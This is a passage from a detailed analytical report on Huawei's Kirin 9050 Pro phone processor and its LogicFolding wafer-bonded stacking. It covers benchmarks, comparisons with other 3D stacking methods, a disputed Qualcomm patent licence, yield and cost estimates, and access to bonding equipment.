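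Identifying the manufacturing process with confidence requires measuring the transistors. The gate pitch of N+3 is only about 6 nanometres smaller than that of N+2, a difference far too small to see with an optical microscope. Laboratory analysis of the previous chip came quickly, and TechInsights' *Huawei Mate 80 Pro Max Teardown Confirms Kirin 9030 Pro* (2025) identified its process as N+3 in December 2025. Neither TechInsights nor SemiAnalysis appears to have published a similar analysis of the Kirin 9050 Pro.

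If the cache die does use N+2, Huawei's "same node" claim is true only of the logic die. That wouldn't undermine the gains from folding, because an older process gives Huawei no advantage. The reported 40% rise in SRAM frequency would be harder to achieve, since larger cells mean longer word lines and bit lines. Huawei's density figure would still be possible, because the N+2 tier would only have to be about two thirds full.

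However, using different processes for the two tiers would make it harder to divide logic freely between them. Gates on the N+2 die would be larger and probably slower, so designers would have good reason to keep the most time-critical calculations on the other die.

### How fast is the chip?

Geekerwan also tested the processor in the Mate XT 2. The table shows the Geekbench 7 benchmark results, as reported in 快科技's *韬定律表现如何！麒麟9050完整性能测试* (2026). The last two columns show the Kirin 9050 Pro's score as a percentage of each chip's score.

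| Chip | Single-core score | Multi-core score | Kirin 9050 Pro, single-core | Kirin 9050 Pro, multi-core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9050 Pro (2026) | 1,813 | 8,159 | 100% | 100% |
| Kirin 9030 Pro (2025) | 1,596 | 6,802 | 114% | 120% |
| Qualcomm Snapdragon 8 Gen 3 (2023) | 1,987 | 7,126 | 91% | 114% |
| MediaTek Dimensity 9400 (2024) | 2,520 | 8,571 | 72% | 95% |
| Apple A17 Pro (2023) | 2,725 | 7,784 | 67% | 105% |
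| Apple A19 Pro (2025) | 3,421 | 10,099 | 53% | 81% |

Several conditions lowered the new Kirin's benchmark scores. Geekbench 7 did not yet properly support Huawei's HarmonyOS operating system, the phone limited the clock speed of the larger cores, and a phone that folds in three is hard to cool. 快科技 estimates that the chip's real performance is 10 to 15% higher than the scores indicate. Adding 15% would bring the single-core score to 2,085, still only 61% of the A19 Pro's.

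The multi-core result is less certain. 快科技 also reports that multi-core performance falls by 15 to 35% in everyday use. If the benchmark score fell by the same percentage, the chip's unrestricted score would be between 9,600 and 12,600, which could be below or above the A19 Pro's.

The single-core gain over the Kirin 9030 Pro, 13.6%, is close to the 12.7% rise in maximum clock frequency. 快科技 doesn't give the frequency during the test, so it's unclear how much more work the new core did per cycle. If it ran at its maximum of 3.1 GHz, it did only about 1% more. If the phone held it 10% below that speed, it did about 12% more, which would fit Huawei's statement that the new core can match the old one at a lower clock frequency.

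Geekerwan's power measurements support Huawei's claims more clearly. At the same clock frequency, the CPU used over 30% less power than the Kirin 9030 Pro's. Its multi-core efficiency almost matched the Dimensity 9400's, which TSMC makes on a much finer 3 nm-class process. 快科技 notes that Huawei achieved this without a new process generation or a major redesign of the CPU cores, so folding is a likely cause, although SMIC may also have improved N+3 over the past year.

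The NPU reached 67.7 trillion operations per second, close to the 70 trillion that Huawei specifies. In games, the chip ran at about the same frame rates as Qualcomm's Snapdragon 8 Elite from 2024 while using less power. But 快科技 describes games running at their full frame rate, so both chips may have reached the games' frame-rate caps.

The Kirin 9050 Pro can only be compared indirectly with Qualcomm's 2025 flagship, the Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5. Ahmad and Wagner report that the Snapdragon and MediaTek's Dimensity 9500 are 2.4 to 2.6 times as fast as the older Kirin 9030 Pro in Wild Life Extreme, a graphics benchmark. Huawei says the 9050 Pro's GPU is 40% faster than the 9030 Pro's. If that holds in this benchmark, the two rivals would still be 1.7 to 1.9 times as fast as the 9050 Pro. IT之家 reports that Huawei doubled the GPU's computing units and cache, so extra hardware accounts for much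 of the gain.

### What does Huawei's 42% compare?

Huawei's 42% performance gain is probably over the previous Mate XTs phone, not over the Kirin 9030 Pro as Global Times described it. TechNode's *Huawei unveils Kirin 9050 Pro chip* (2026) says Huawei was comparing the two phones as a whole. TrendForce's *Huawei, Xiaomi Unveil New Foldables on Same Day* (2026) adds that the Mate XTs has a Kirin 9020, a 2024 chip, and gives gains of 24% in single-core and 52% in multi-core performance.

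The 42% therefore covers two generations of chips, including SMIC's move from N+2 to N+3, which is unrelated to folding. Geekerwan's results fit this. If the last generation raised single-core performance by 13.6%, the one before it must have raised it by about 9% for the total gain to be 24% (1.24/1.136 = 1.09).

Huawei reports a 31% gain for the Mate 90 Pro Max over a phone with the Kirin 9030 Pro, and 雷峰网 reports a 25% gain for the CPU. Geekerwan measured gains of 14% for a single core and 20% for all cores, but in a phone that limited the chip. ePrice's *中國產晶片實力解密 華為 Mate 90 Pro Max 跑分曝光， Kirin 9050 Pro 九核心規格揭曉* reports that the new chip still has nine CPU cores, so the number of cores can't explain the difference between generations.

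### How far behind Apple is it?

The research firm Bernstein estimates that the Kirin 9050 Pro narrowed Huawei's lag behind Apple in mobile chips from about four years to about three. IT之家 reports that Bernstein calls the chip an underestimated breakthrough but sees yield and heat as challenges for mass production.

The A17 Pro was Apple's newest phone chip three years before the Kirin 9050 Pro. iXBT's *Недооценённый прорыв* (2026) says in its headline that Huawei has overtaken the A17 Pro in Geekbench, though it remains far behind Apple's current A20 Pro. In Geekerwan's results, the Kirin beats the A17 Pro only in the multi-core score, and the A17 Pro's single-core score is 50% higher than the Kirin's.

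Single-core performance suggests a longer gap. Ahmad and Wagner found that the performance core in Apple's M1, a computer chip from 2020, was 57% faster in integer calculations than the Kirin 9030 Pro's at similar power. If the new Kirin is 14 to 25% faster than the 9030 Pro on the same test, the M1's core is still 26 to 38% faster than the new Kirin's, which would put Huawei at least six years behind.

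## How does LogicFolding differ from other ways of stacking chips?

LogicFolding has more vertical connections per unit area than other stacked processors on sale, so designers can divide a circuit into smaller pieces. Several laboratory methods divide circuits even more finely, down to stacking the two transistors of a single gate. Splitting a processor core between two dies is an old idea, which Intel simulated in detail in 2006.

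The table orders the main approaches from the coarsest division to the finest. The pitches are typical values and vary somewhat between products.

| Approach | What each layer holds | What joins the layers | Pitch | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chiplets on an interposer (2.5D) | Whole dies, side by side on a shared base | Solder bumps | About 35–55 μm | On sale |
| Stacked memory (HBM) | Whole memory dies | TSVs and solder bumps | About 40–55 μm | On sale |
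| Cache on logic (AMD 3D V-Cache) | Processor cores on one die, extra cache on the other | Hybrid bonding and TSVs | 9 μm | On sale since 2022 |
| Logic die on base die (TSMC SoIC, Intel Foveros Direct, Samsung X-Cube) | Computing logic on one die; cache, input/output and network on the other | Hybrid bonding, or solder bumps in the first X-Cube chips | About 6–9 μm bonded, tens of μm with solder | SoIC on sale, Foveros Direct entering production, bonded X-Cube in preparation |
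| Folded logic (Huawei LogicFolding) | Parts of the same functional block | Hybrid bonding of whole wafers | 1.5 μm | On sale since September 2026 |
| CMOS 2.0 (imec) | Different kinds of circuit from one SoC, each on its own process | Hybrid bonding of whole wafers | 0.25–0.4 μm | Experimental |
| Monolithic 3D | Groups of gates or memory cells | Vias made along with the upper tier | About 0.1 μm is possible | Experimental |
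| Stacked transistors (CFET) | The two transistors of one gate | Nothing, since they form one structure | 42–45 nm between gates | Experimental |

Suppose a tier holds 155 million transistors per square millimetre, Huawei's figure for its flat chip, and each gate uses four transistors. At a pitch of 40 micrometres, there is one vertical connection for every 62,000 gates. At 9 micrometres there is one for every 3,100 gates, at 1.5 micrometres one for every 87, and at 0.4 micrometres one for every six. Many connections carry power instead of signals, so there are more gates per signal connection than these figures suggest. Designers can also divide a chip into much larger blocks than the pitch requires.

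### Stacking or joining whole dies

A chiplet is a small die that performs some of a larger chip's functions. In 2.5D packaging, several chiplets sit side by side on an interposer, a piece of silicon that contains wiring but usually no transistors. *Technical Challenges for Ultra Fine Pitch Hybrid Bonding* (2026) lists the low yield and high design cost of large single dies among the reasons for the move to chiplets. A manufacturer can also make each chiplet on the process that suits it best.

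A signal between two chiplets on an interposer goes down through a solder bump, a few millimetres sideways and up through another bump. This path is often longer than it would be on one large die. Interposers therefore suit connections that carry a lot of data but can tolerate a delay of several clock cycles. Huawei wanted to shorten the wires inside a processor core, which interposers don't do.

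High-bandwidth memory, or HBM, stacks up to sixteen dies of DRAM, the type of memory used as a computer's main memory. Each die holds complete memory arrays, and TSVs carry data through the stack to a base die. An HBM4 stack has 2,048 data connections, while Huawei reports five million or more signal connections between the tiers of its phone chip. AI processors usually have several HBM stacks next to them on an interposer, so many products combine the two methods.

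Memory makers are working on finer stacks. VLSI Symposium's *Technical Highlights from the 2026 Symposium on VLSI Technology and Circuits* (2026) describes an experimental memory from SAIMEMORY, Intel and two partners, with eight DRAM layers bonded without solder on top of a logic layer. Each DRAM layer's silicon is about 3 micrometres thick. At the usual ratio of depth to width, TSVs through silicon this thin could be only 0.3 micrometres across, which would help Huawei if it added a third tier.

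### Cache on one die, cores on the other

AMD's 3D V-Cache is the best-known stacked product and the one that reviewers compare with the Kirin 9050 Pro. AMD uses hybrid bonding, at a pitch of 9 micrometres, to join a die with 64 megabytes of cache to a die with processor cores. It first put the cache above the cores, but since 2024 it has put the cache below them in its desktop processors, so that the cores, which run hotter, are next to the cooler. Bùi describes the same order in the Kirin.

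The two chips differ in how close to the core they place the boundary between dies. AMD stacks part of the L3 cache. Several cores share this cache, and it takes roughly 50 clock cycles to respond, so a few extra cycles to reach another die hardly matter. The L1 cache has to respond in about four or five cycles, and according to Bùi, Huawei moved both L1 and L2 to the other die.

The finer pitch shortens signal paths here, although a coarse one would provide enough connections. Suppose a cache needs 1,100 connections, about as many as in the earlier example of moving a whole cache. At a 9-micrometre pitch, they fill a square about 300 micrometres on a side, and a signal from the middle may have to travel 300 micrometres along the wires to reach a corner. At a 1.5-micrometre pitch, both distances shrink to about 50 micrometres. At the 0.2 picoseconds per micrometre used earlier, the longest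 path takes 60 picoseconds at the coarser pitch and 10 at the finer one. A clock cycle at 3.1 GHz lasts 323 picoseconds, so an extra 60 picoseconds each way would be a long delay for an L1 cache but a small one for L3.

TSMC sells its version of hybrid bonding as SoIC, and AMD uses it for 3D V-Cache and for AI processors that stack computing dies on base dies. *Technical Challenges for Ultra Fine Pitch Hybrid Bonding* calls hybrid bonding necessary at pitches of 10 micrometres or less. Futurum Group reports that SoIC is in high-volume production and that Intel's equivalent, Foveros Direct, is entering production.

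The Clearwater Forest server processor uses Foveros Direct to stack cores made on Intel's 18A process on top of base dies made on the older Intel 3. Intel also built an AI processor using the same two processes, with temperature and voltage sensors less than 216 micrometres apart. According to the VLSI Symposium, monitoring the chip in real time and slowing individual cores when necessary reduced the delay in AI workloads by 24%. Heat is evidently a practical concern in these stacks too.

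Samsung introduced X-Cube in 2020 with a test chip that stacked SRAM on logic. The first version uses solder bumps, and Samsung has been preparing one with direct copper bonds.

Designers using any of the three companies' methods usually divide a chip between blocks that already exchange data through a well-defined interface. They can then reuse a base die with several different computing dies, which is harder if a single core spans both dies.

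### Finer than LogicFolding

CMOS 2.0 is a proposal from imec, a Belgian research centre that develops manufacturing methods with the chip industry. The proposal would split an SoC into several tiers and give each one the kind of transistor it needs. For example, one tier could have fast transistors for critical logic, another could have densely packed ones for the rest of the logic, and others could hold memory or distribute power. To a designer, the tiers would still behave as one chip.

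This is close to Huawei's idea of a continuous fabric, but imec's bonds are finer. Imec has bonded test wafers at a pitch of 400 nanometres and later at 250, while Huawei's eventual target is 480. According to an unconfirmed report, the cache die in Huawei's first chip uses an older process. If that is right, the chip may also be a step towards tiers with different transistors.

Monolithic 3D is another name for the sequential integration described earlier. It doesn't require aligning two finished wafers, so the vertical connections can be nearly as fine as ordinary wiring. The main obstacle is the heat needed to make the upper transistors.

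One solution is to use other materials for the upper tiers. trackr.live's *Two Ways to Go Vertical* compares LogicFolding with a chip from a Stanford-led team, made by the American manufacturer SkyWater. The chip's lower tier has ordinary silicon transistors. The upper tiers have carbon nanotube transistors and a type of memory that stores bits as changes in electrical resistance, both of which SkyWater could make at 415 °C or below. In measurements, the chip had about four times the throughput of a comparable flat one. The team also simulated designs with more tiers and found a gain of about twelve times on AI workloads.

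Those gains are much larger than Huawei's, but they start from a different baseline. SkyWater used a 90/130 nm process several generations older than SMIC's, and the team built the chip specifically to move data between memory and logic. trackr.live also points out that nobody has shown that carbon nanotube transistors behave consistently enough for mass production. Before the Kirin went on sale, the site contrasted Stanford's stacking of memory on logic with Huawei's stacking of logic on logic. The teardowns weaken that contrast because they show that much of the Kirin's lower die is memory too.

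The other solution is to make the lower transistors withstand the heat. IBM built one type of transistor from silicon-germanium that remains stable above 900 °C, then made a silicon transistor on top of it. This was presented at the VLSI Symposium as a step towards building several tiers in sequence. Ordinary copper wiring between the tiers wouldn't survive such temperatures, so for now the method is better suited to stacking transistors than whole circuits.

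The complementary field-effect transistor, or CFET, makes the finest division by stacking a gate's two transistors of opposite polarity, which normally lie side by side. At the 2026 symposium, Samsung presented CFETs with a gate pitch of 42 nanometres, and Intel presented working inverters at 45 nanometres. SMIC's N+3 process, which places the transistors side by side, has a gate pitch of 57 nanometres.

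Unlike LogicFolding, CFETs can shorten the wires between neighbouring gates, because they make the cells smaller. A manufacturer could eventually use both, with CFETs inside each tier and hybrid bonds between tiers. But CFETs require extremely precise manufacturing, so they can't replace the fine processes that Huawei lacks.

### Intel's two-tier Pentium 4

*Die Stacking (3D) Microarchitecture* (2006), by Black, Annavaram and colleagues, examines the effects of splitting an Intel processor from the Pentium 4 family between two dies. The dies would sit face to face, as in the Kirin 2026. The Intel team simulated the processor and its temperature but did not build it or assess whether a factory could make it.

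Processors divide the work on each instruction into steps called pipeline stages, and each stage takes one clock cycle. The Pentium 4 had unusually many short stages to run at a high clock frequency. At that speed, signals could not always cross the chip within one cycle, so some stages did little except move data.

Intel's engineers looked for stages they could remove by rearranging the layout. Two examples show how this worked.

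- Data from the L1 cache had to travel from the far edge of the cache to the furthest calculating unit, which cost at least one full cycle. With the cache on one die and the units directly opposite on the other, the longest route was half as long, and the extra cycle disappeared.
- The registers for decimal numbers, which hold values the processor is about to use, sat on the far side of another unit from the circuits that needed them. The detour cost two cycles. On two dies, all three could be close together.

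The new layout removed about 25% of the pipeline stages and made the processor 15% faster at the same clock frequency. Faster decimal arithmetic contributed about 4%, and quicker completion of memory writes about 3%. Eight other changes contributed between 0.2% and 2% each, and the ten gains compound to 15%.

Power fell by 15%, from 147 to 125 watts. The stacked design needed half as many repeaters and intermediate storage elements along its wires, and its clock network's wiring had half the resistance and capacitance. Since the processor did 15% more work with 15% less power, it used 26% less energy per unit of work (0.85/1.15 = 0.74).

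Huawei's CPU core appears to save only about 12% at the same voltage, according to the earlier estimate. One explanation is that the Pentium 4 had more to gain, because its designers had accepted so much wire delay in exchange for a fast clock. Another difference is that Intel's figure comes from a simulation, while Huawei's comes from a finished chip.

The stack used 85% of the original's power in half the footprint, so its average power density was 70% higher. The engineers repeatedly moved blocks to keep hot ones apart, and reported an increase of only 30%, presumably at the hottest spots. The peak temperature still rose from about 99 to 113 °C. It would have reached 125 °C if power density had doubled.

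A designer could use the gains in different ways. Black and colleagues calculated these options.

| Option | Voltage | Clock frequency | Performance | Power | Peak temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat processor | 100% | 100% | 100% | 147 W | 99 °C |
| Two dies, same power | 100% | 118% | 129% | 147 W | 127 °C |
| Two dies, same frequency | 100% | 100% | 115% | 125 W | 113 °C |
| Two dies, same temperature | 92% | 92% | 108% | 97 W | 99 °C |
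| Two dies, same performance | 82% | 82% | 100% | 68 W | 77 °C |

The estimate of a 29% gain at equal power is too optimistic because it assumes the clock can run 18% faster without a higher voltage. The other calculations assume that frequency and voltage rise and fall together. If that is also true here, power is proportional to the cube of the frequency, so the extra 22 watts allow a clock only about 6% faster. Performance would then be about 20% higher than the flat processor's.

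The last row resembles Huawei's comparison at equal performance. Power falls by 54%, but rearranging the layout accounts for only 15% by itself. The rest comes from lowering the voltage and clock speed, as does most of Huawei's 41% reduction.

### Why the industry did not follow

The Pentium 4 was a favourable case for stacking, and Intel abandoned its design the same year. Its replacement, Core 2, had a much shorter pipeline and did more work per cycle. In an ordinary core, designers can usually place the few most critical units next to each other on a flat die, which leaves fewer cycles for a second die to remove.

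In the same paper's other experiment, Black and colleagues tried an easier way to use stacking. They put 32 megabytes of DRAM on a Core 2 Duo as a cache and removed the original 4-megabyte SRAM cache. The average number of cycles per memory access fell by 13% across a set of demanding programs, and by as much as 55% in one. The peak temperature rose by less than 0.1 °C. Memory produces little heat, and a cache can be stacked on a core without redesigning the core. The industry eventually adopted this approach, and the best-known example is AMD's 3D V-Cache.

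Making folded logic would also have been difficult in 2006. Manufacturers could not yet bond processor wafers with dense copper connections in volume, and engineers had no commercial software for placing one circuit on two dies. Even with both, a folded processor would have needed expensive processing on two wafers.

Meanwhile, companies with access to the newest factories could wait for the next process, which brought smaller, more efficient transistors and already worked with their design tools. In LaPedus's article in *Foundryecosystem Report*, Hutcheson argues that EUV let Western companies put off other kinds of innovation, while the restrictions forced Huawei to pursue them. That seems a good explanation of the timing, since folding became worthwhile for Huawei in 2026 partly because it no longer had access to the cheaper alternatives.

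### Is LogicFolding new?

In his first analysis, published ten days after Huawei's keynote, Hutcheson wrote that "HiSilicon has simply rebranded advanced packaging as LogicFolding", and pointed to IBM's earlier work on stacked logic and to imec's CMOS 2.0.

His later answers to LaPedus are more favourable. He still sees nothing new in the concept of LogicFolding but calls it "really new in branding and execution". He says Western companies mostly use stacking to combine separate chips in one package and still design each SoC on a flat plane. Huawei designs the critical timing paths in three dimensions. Hutcheson expects the result to be "good enough" but not the best available, because the underlying manufacturing process is old. He also calls LogicFolding a wake-up call for Western design software suppliers.

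The two assessments differ mainly in what counts as packaging. He Tingbo rejects the term, describing hybrid bonding in the September paper as "closer to welding than to packaging" and treating it as a step in making the device. *Technical Challenges for Ultra Fine Pitch Hybrid Bonding* gives this view some support. It notes that bonding at less than 10 micrometres needs the capabilities of a factory that makes a chip's metal wiring, and that designers have to plan the whole product with that factory from the start. But this is also true of TSMC's SoIC, so it doesn't make LogicFolding unique.

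He also writes that Huawei reached the 1.5-micrometre pitch on "40-nm tooling", which presumably means equipment from a 40 nm-class production line. Pads this size are far larger than the smallest features on a modern chip, so printing them doesn't require EUV or even the best DUV machines. Aligning and polishing the wafers precisely enough is harder than printing the pads.

According to a translated news report posted in Nenni's forum thread, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the AI chip company Nvidia, called the method a breakthrough for Huawei but no threat to TSMC, which has worked on die stacking and hybrid bonding for nearly a decade. He also said that stacking could give Huawei two, three or even four times as many transistors without a finer process. Huang has reasons to sound confident in TSMC, because it makes Nvidia's most important products. But the argument about density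 supports his view, because TSMC can stack chips made with finer processes and keep its lead.

According to Futurum Group, Huawei's connection pitch is finer than anything TSMC or Intel has shown in volume production, if the figures are accurate. A pitch of 1.5 micrometres allows 36 times as many connections per unit of area as one of 9 micrometres. Futurum Group adds that Huawei needs its method to work in only one tightly controlled design, while TSMC and Intel have to make theirs work for dozens of customers. A coarser pitch may therefore be a sensible commercial choice for them rather than a technical limit.

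Laboratories have achieved pitches finer than 1.5 micrometres. LaPedus reports that the French research institute CEA-Leti has used die-to-wafer bonding to make a working test device with a 1-micrometre pitch. imec's wafer bonds are several times finer than that.

The table separates the older parts of LogicFolding from those that appear to be new.

| Part of LogicFolding | Closest earlier example |
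|---|---|
| Splitting a processor core between two dies | Intel's simulation of 2006 |
| Bonding whole wafers with copper pads in mass production | Sony's camera sensors from 2016, and later flash memory |
| Placing cache beneath the processor cores | AMD's desktop processors from 2024 |
| Choosing a tier for each individual gate | University layouts such as those made with Compact-2D in 2018 |
| Moving a core's L1 and L2 caches to another die | Intel's 2006 study for L1; no clear example in a mass-produced processor |
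| Bonds 1.5 micrometres apart across a whole processor | No clear example in mass production |

Huawei's most defensible claim to novelty is therefore that it sold a phone processor with very fine bonds. Phone chips are a hard place to start because they have little cooling and have to be cheap enough to make in large numbers. Earlier stacked phone and laptop chips had much coarser connections. Intel's Lakefield, a laptop processor from 2020, joined its cores to a base die with solder bumps 50 micrometres apart, which gives about one connection for every thousand in the Kirin.

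There is less evidence that LogicFolding divides a circuit gate by gate. According to trackr.live, the description of individual cells spread over two layers comes from press reports, not Huawei's release. The teardowns haven't confirmed it either, so the first chip may just be a much finer version of AMD's approach.

### The reported Qualcomm licence

A patent deal with Qualcomm, the American phone chip designer, seemed to provide outside support for Huawei's claim to have invented something valuable. On 5 October 2026, the two companies announced a broad agreement to license their patents to each other for several years. Yicai Global's *Huawei, Qualcomm Ink Multi-Year Patent Deal Covering 5G, AI* (2026) reports that it covers 5G, computing, AI and networking. Qualcomm will also buy some of Huawei's US patents. The deal still needed regulatory approval when the companies announced it.

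The same day, Bloomberg's *Qualcomm Licenses Patents on Huawei’s LogicFolding Chip Tech* (2026) reported that Qualcomm had agreed to license the patents behind LogicFolding. It called this a win for Huawei that helped validate its chipmaking. A Huawei spokesperson told Bloomberg that the wider agreement covered 5G devices, AI services, networks and optical connections for chips.

A day later, Qualcomm said in a statement, which IT之家 translated into Chinese, that claims linking the agreement to LogicFolding were untrue. It also rejected reports that it would pay more than it received. Qualcomm told the Chinese newspaper 每日经济新闻 the same and confirmed that it would buy some Huawei patents unrelated to cellular communication. Downing's article of 7 October, the day after the denial, still has the reported licence in its headline.

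The agreement's terms are confidential, so outsiders can't check which patents it covers. A broad licence might include some patents on folding even if neither company had them in mind, which would explain why the two accounts differ. But Qualcomm is a party to the contract and its denial is specific, so the report is not good evidence that Qualcomm wanted the technology.

Even a confirmed licence would have shown less than the headlines suggested. Large technology companies often license whole collections of patents to avoid lawsuits, including many patents they never intend to use. Patent examiners check whether an invention is new and not obvious, but they don't measure its speed, yield or cost. A licence also wouldn't normally include Huawei's design software or bonding process. Qualcomm doesn't manufacture its own processors, so it would still need a foundry able to make folded chips.

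## Can it be made economically and extended to AI chips?

Huawei can make folded chips in volume, since it already sells phones that contain them, but it hasn't published what they cost or what share of them work. A folded phone chip probably takes about twice as much wafer area as a flat one. AI processors are much larger and use far more power, and Huawei doesn't plan to fold one until around 2030.

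### What the second tier costs

A folded chip needs a die from each of two processed wafers, plus polishing, bonding and thinning to stack them. A 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 450 dies the size of the Kirin 9030 Pro, or 525 the size of one tier of the Kirin 9050 Pro. Because each 9050 Pro uses two dies, a wafer provides enough silicon for only about 260 chips.

Not every die works, and engineers call the share that do the yield. *Adaptive 3D-IC TSV Fault Tolerance Structure Generation* (2018) gives a rough formula, which for two bonded wafers is

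Y = Y₁ · Y₂ · Y_bond · Y_TSV

Y₁ and Y₂ are the yields of the two tiers, and the other terms are the shares of stacks that survive bonding faults and TSV faults. If 80% of the dies on each wafer work and 95% of stacks survive both kinds of fault, the overall yield is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.95, or about 61%.

Bonding whole wafers wastes good dies because each die is paired with whatever lies opposite. A factory can test both wafers first, but it can't swap out the faulty dies. If 80 of the 100 dies on each wafer are good, about 64 pairs will have two good dies, 4 will have two bad ones and 32 will have one of each. With die-to-wafer bonding, the factory could pair the good dies with each other and end up with 76 working chips instead of 61. However, *YAP+* (2025), a yield model for both methods, describes bonding whole wafers as more efficient in high volume and better at aligning the pads.

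The real loss may be smaller than in this example. Faults often cluster near the edge of a wafer, so bad dies tend to line up with other bad dies when the wafers are stacked. If exactly the same positions failed on both wafers, 76% of the stacks would work even without sorting.

Most of the loss also comes from the amount of silicon, not from stacking it. In the simplest model, defects fall on a wafer at random, and the yield of a die with area A is

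Y = e^(−D·A)

where D is the number of defects per unit of area. An 80% yield for a tier of 120.65 square millimetres means 0.185 defects per square centimetre. A flat chip containing the same 241 square millimetres of silicon would have a yield of 64%, so folding it costs only the additional bonding loss.

But the previous Kirin used much less silicon. At the same defect density, 77% of its dies would work, or about 346 per wafer, compared with 160 folded chips. Each working folded chip would take 2.2 times as much wafer area.

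Smaller dies reduce both kinds of loss. In *CATCH* (2025), a cost model for products made from several dies, a larger bonding surface is less likely to be free of particles. If particles cause all of the 5% bonding loss, the model's formula implies about 31 harmful particles per wafer. With tiers half the area, 89% of the dies on each wafer would work, 97% of the bonds would succeed, and the overall yield would rise from 61% to 78%.

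Wccftech reports that Huawei expects the design to cut costs by 30%, but is sceptical because SMIC's repeated patterning steps are expensive and cause defects. The comparison is unlikely to be with a flat chip on the same process, because Huawei's own density figures imply that the folded chip uses 30% more silicon per transistor (155/119), and bonding and lower yields would add to the cost. Huawei may be comparing it with the cost of reaching the same density through a finer DUV process. He calls the roadmap "economically viable" but gives no costs.

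An earlier stacked processor, Intel's Lakefield, failed commercially because of heat and cost, and only two consumer products used it, according to Caixin's *Huawei’s Chip Design Vision Faces Reality Check* (2026).

### What does "~100% with smart redundancy" mean?

Huawei's yield figure of "~100%" most likely refers to the connections between the tiers. He Tingbo lists it among bonding and TSV specifications, and Silicon Semiconductor, in its account of her keynote, also links high repair rates to redundant TSVs.

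Redundant bonds can make the connections extremely reliable. Suppose a chip has five million signals, each with one bond, and one bond in a million fails. The average chip would have five broken signals, and fewer than 1% of chips would have none. If each signal has two bonds and needs only one, it fails only when both bonds do, which happens for one pair in a trillion. Only about one chip in 200,000 would then have a broken signal. This would take ten million bonds, and the Kirin has about 50 million.

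The calculation assumes that bonds fail independently, but a dust particle can leave a gap that breaks every bond within several millimetres, so a spare next to the original would fail too. *Technical Challenges for Ultra Fine Pitch Hybrid Bonding* identifies such gaps, both microscopic ones and larger ones at the edges, as a key barrier to high-volume production.

Spare connections don't repair broken transistors either. Even with perfect bonding, the stack in the example would yield only 64%. A yield near 100% for finished chips would require almost every die on both wafers to work, which isn't plausible for a process as demanding as N+3.

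Other kinds of redundancy can raise the yield of the tiers themselves. Memory usually has spare rows and columns, which can replace faulty ones after testing. If the lower tier is mostly cache and spares repair half of its bad dies, its yield rises from 80% to 90% and the whole stack's yield rises to 68%. Manufacturers can also switch off a faulty graphics or AI core. Folding makes this less effective, because a core that spans both tiers fails if either half is bad.

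### Can Huawei get the machines?

Epoch AI finds that most of the equipment for hybrid bonding is outside export controls. The table shows its assessment of the main steps.

| Step | Main suppliers outside China | Under export controls? |
|---|---|---|
| Etching holes for TSVs | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Only Lam's machines |
| Filling TSVs with copper | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Yes |
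| Thinning wafers | DISCO, Accretech | Limited restrictions |
| Bonding whole wafers | EV Group | No |
| Bonding dies onto wafers | Besi, Applied Materials | No |
| Checking alignment and finding defects | KLA, Onto Innovation, Camtek | No |

Better alignment and efficiency in volume are probably stronger reasons for Huawei to bond whole wafers than export controls. B.W. Yang attributes the choice to strict US, Dutch and Japanese controls on die-to-wafer machines. But Epoch AI reports that China's share of sales at Besi, the leading maker of those machines, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter. Although Besi also sells other equipment, the increase is hard to reconcile with a strict ban.

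Huawei still depends heavily on Austria's EV Group for wafer bonding. Yang says in TechSoda's report that the Chinese toolmakers Naura and Piotech, with money from a state investment fund, can supply machines for a 1.5-micrometre pitch. Other evidence suggests the domestic equipment is less mature. AsiaAI.FYI's *China's Advanced Packaging Push* (2026), a summary of a Korean news report, says that much of the new equipment from Naura, AMEC and Hwatsing is still in early validation. Yicai Global's *China’s Naura to Buy Semiconductor Packaging Equipment Startup for USD61 Million* reports that the company Naura is buying has not yet reached mass production.

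Among Chinese companies, Hwatsing already makes polishing machines, and the memory manufacturer YMTC uses hybrid bonding for its flash memory. But flash is easier to stack than a processor because it tolerates faults well and produces little heat. Whole-wafer bonding helps domestic toolmakers because it needs a simpler machine. Zhang, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *ASML Is Building a Hybrid Bonding Tool*, call die-to-wafer equipment harder to make and name alignment and particle control as the two factors that determine bonding yield.

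### How many folded chips is Huawei making?

Huawei has not released production or yield figures. In October, Huawei's Xu Songyu said nobody knew at first whether high-yield mass production was possible. According to Yicai Global's *Huawei Announces 100 Million Shipments for Products With its Kirin Chips*, Xu added that the results at every stage met or exceeded expectations. The headline's count of 100 million products starts in 2023, so nearly all of them contain flat chips.

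So far, Huawei uses its folded chip, the Kirin 9050 Pro, only in its most expensive phones. *Chinese tech giant Huawei unveils Mate 90 series smartphones* (Chu, 2026) lists a Kirin 9030 in the standard Mate 90, a Kirin 9035 in the Pro and the Kirin 9050 Pro in the Pro Max. The three phones start at 5,999, 6,999 and 9,499 yuan respectively. Huawei's press release, carried in LiveNews.co.nz's *Huawei Launches the HUAWEI Mate 90 Series* (2026), advertises the "Tau Chipset" across the whole series in its headline but mentions LogicFolding only for the Pro Max and above.

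Expensive phones have more room in their price for a costly chip, and they sell in smaller numbers. The restriction could therefore reflect high costs or limited supply. It could also be ordinary marketing, since phone makers often keep their best chip for their best models.

Retail prices don't show how much the chip costs. AsiaOne's *Huawei unveils Mate 90 phones, leans on homegrown chip design* (2026), a Reuters report, says that one version of the Pro Max costs 2,000 yuan more than its predecessor did. It also quotes Huawei's consumer chief, Richard Yu (Yu Chengdong), as saying that higher memory prices added an average of $200 per handset. That is about 1,340 yuan, or two thirds of the increase, and the added cost may have been higher for a premium phone with a lot of memory. The Mate XT 2 introduced the same chip without a price increase, according to the headline of Gao and Chen's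 *Huawei Mate XT 2 debuts Kirin 9050 Pro at unchanged price* (2026).

Wafers are the clearer constraint. Yu told reporters that China's advanced chip capacity remains "very limited" and that Huawei's Ascend AI processors draw on the same capacity. With the yields assumed above, a million folded phone chips take about 6,300 wafers, compared with 2,900 for flat ones. The extra 3,400 wafers could have supplied the computing dies for more than 100,000 Ascend 950 processors. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million Ascends of all types in 2026, so the trade-off would matter if it sold many millions of folded phones. But Epoch AI considers memory an even tighter limit on Ascend production, so Huawei might not have been able to turn all those wafers into finished AI processors.

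### From 3.1 to 4 GHz

Huawei plans to raise the clock frequency of the Kirin's performance core every year until 2029. TechSoda described the status of each chip in July.

| Chip | Frequency | Length of one clock cycle | Status in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
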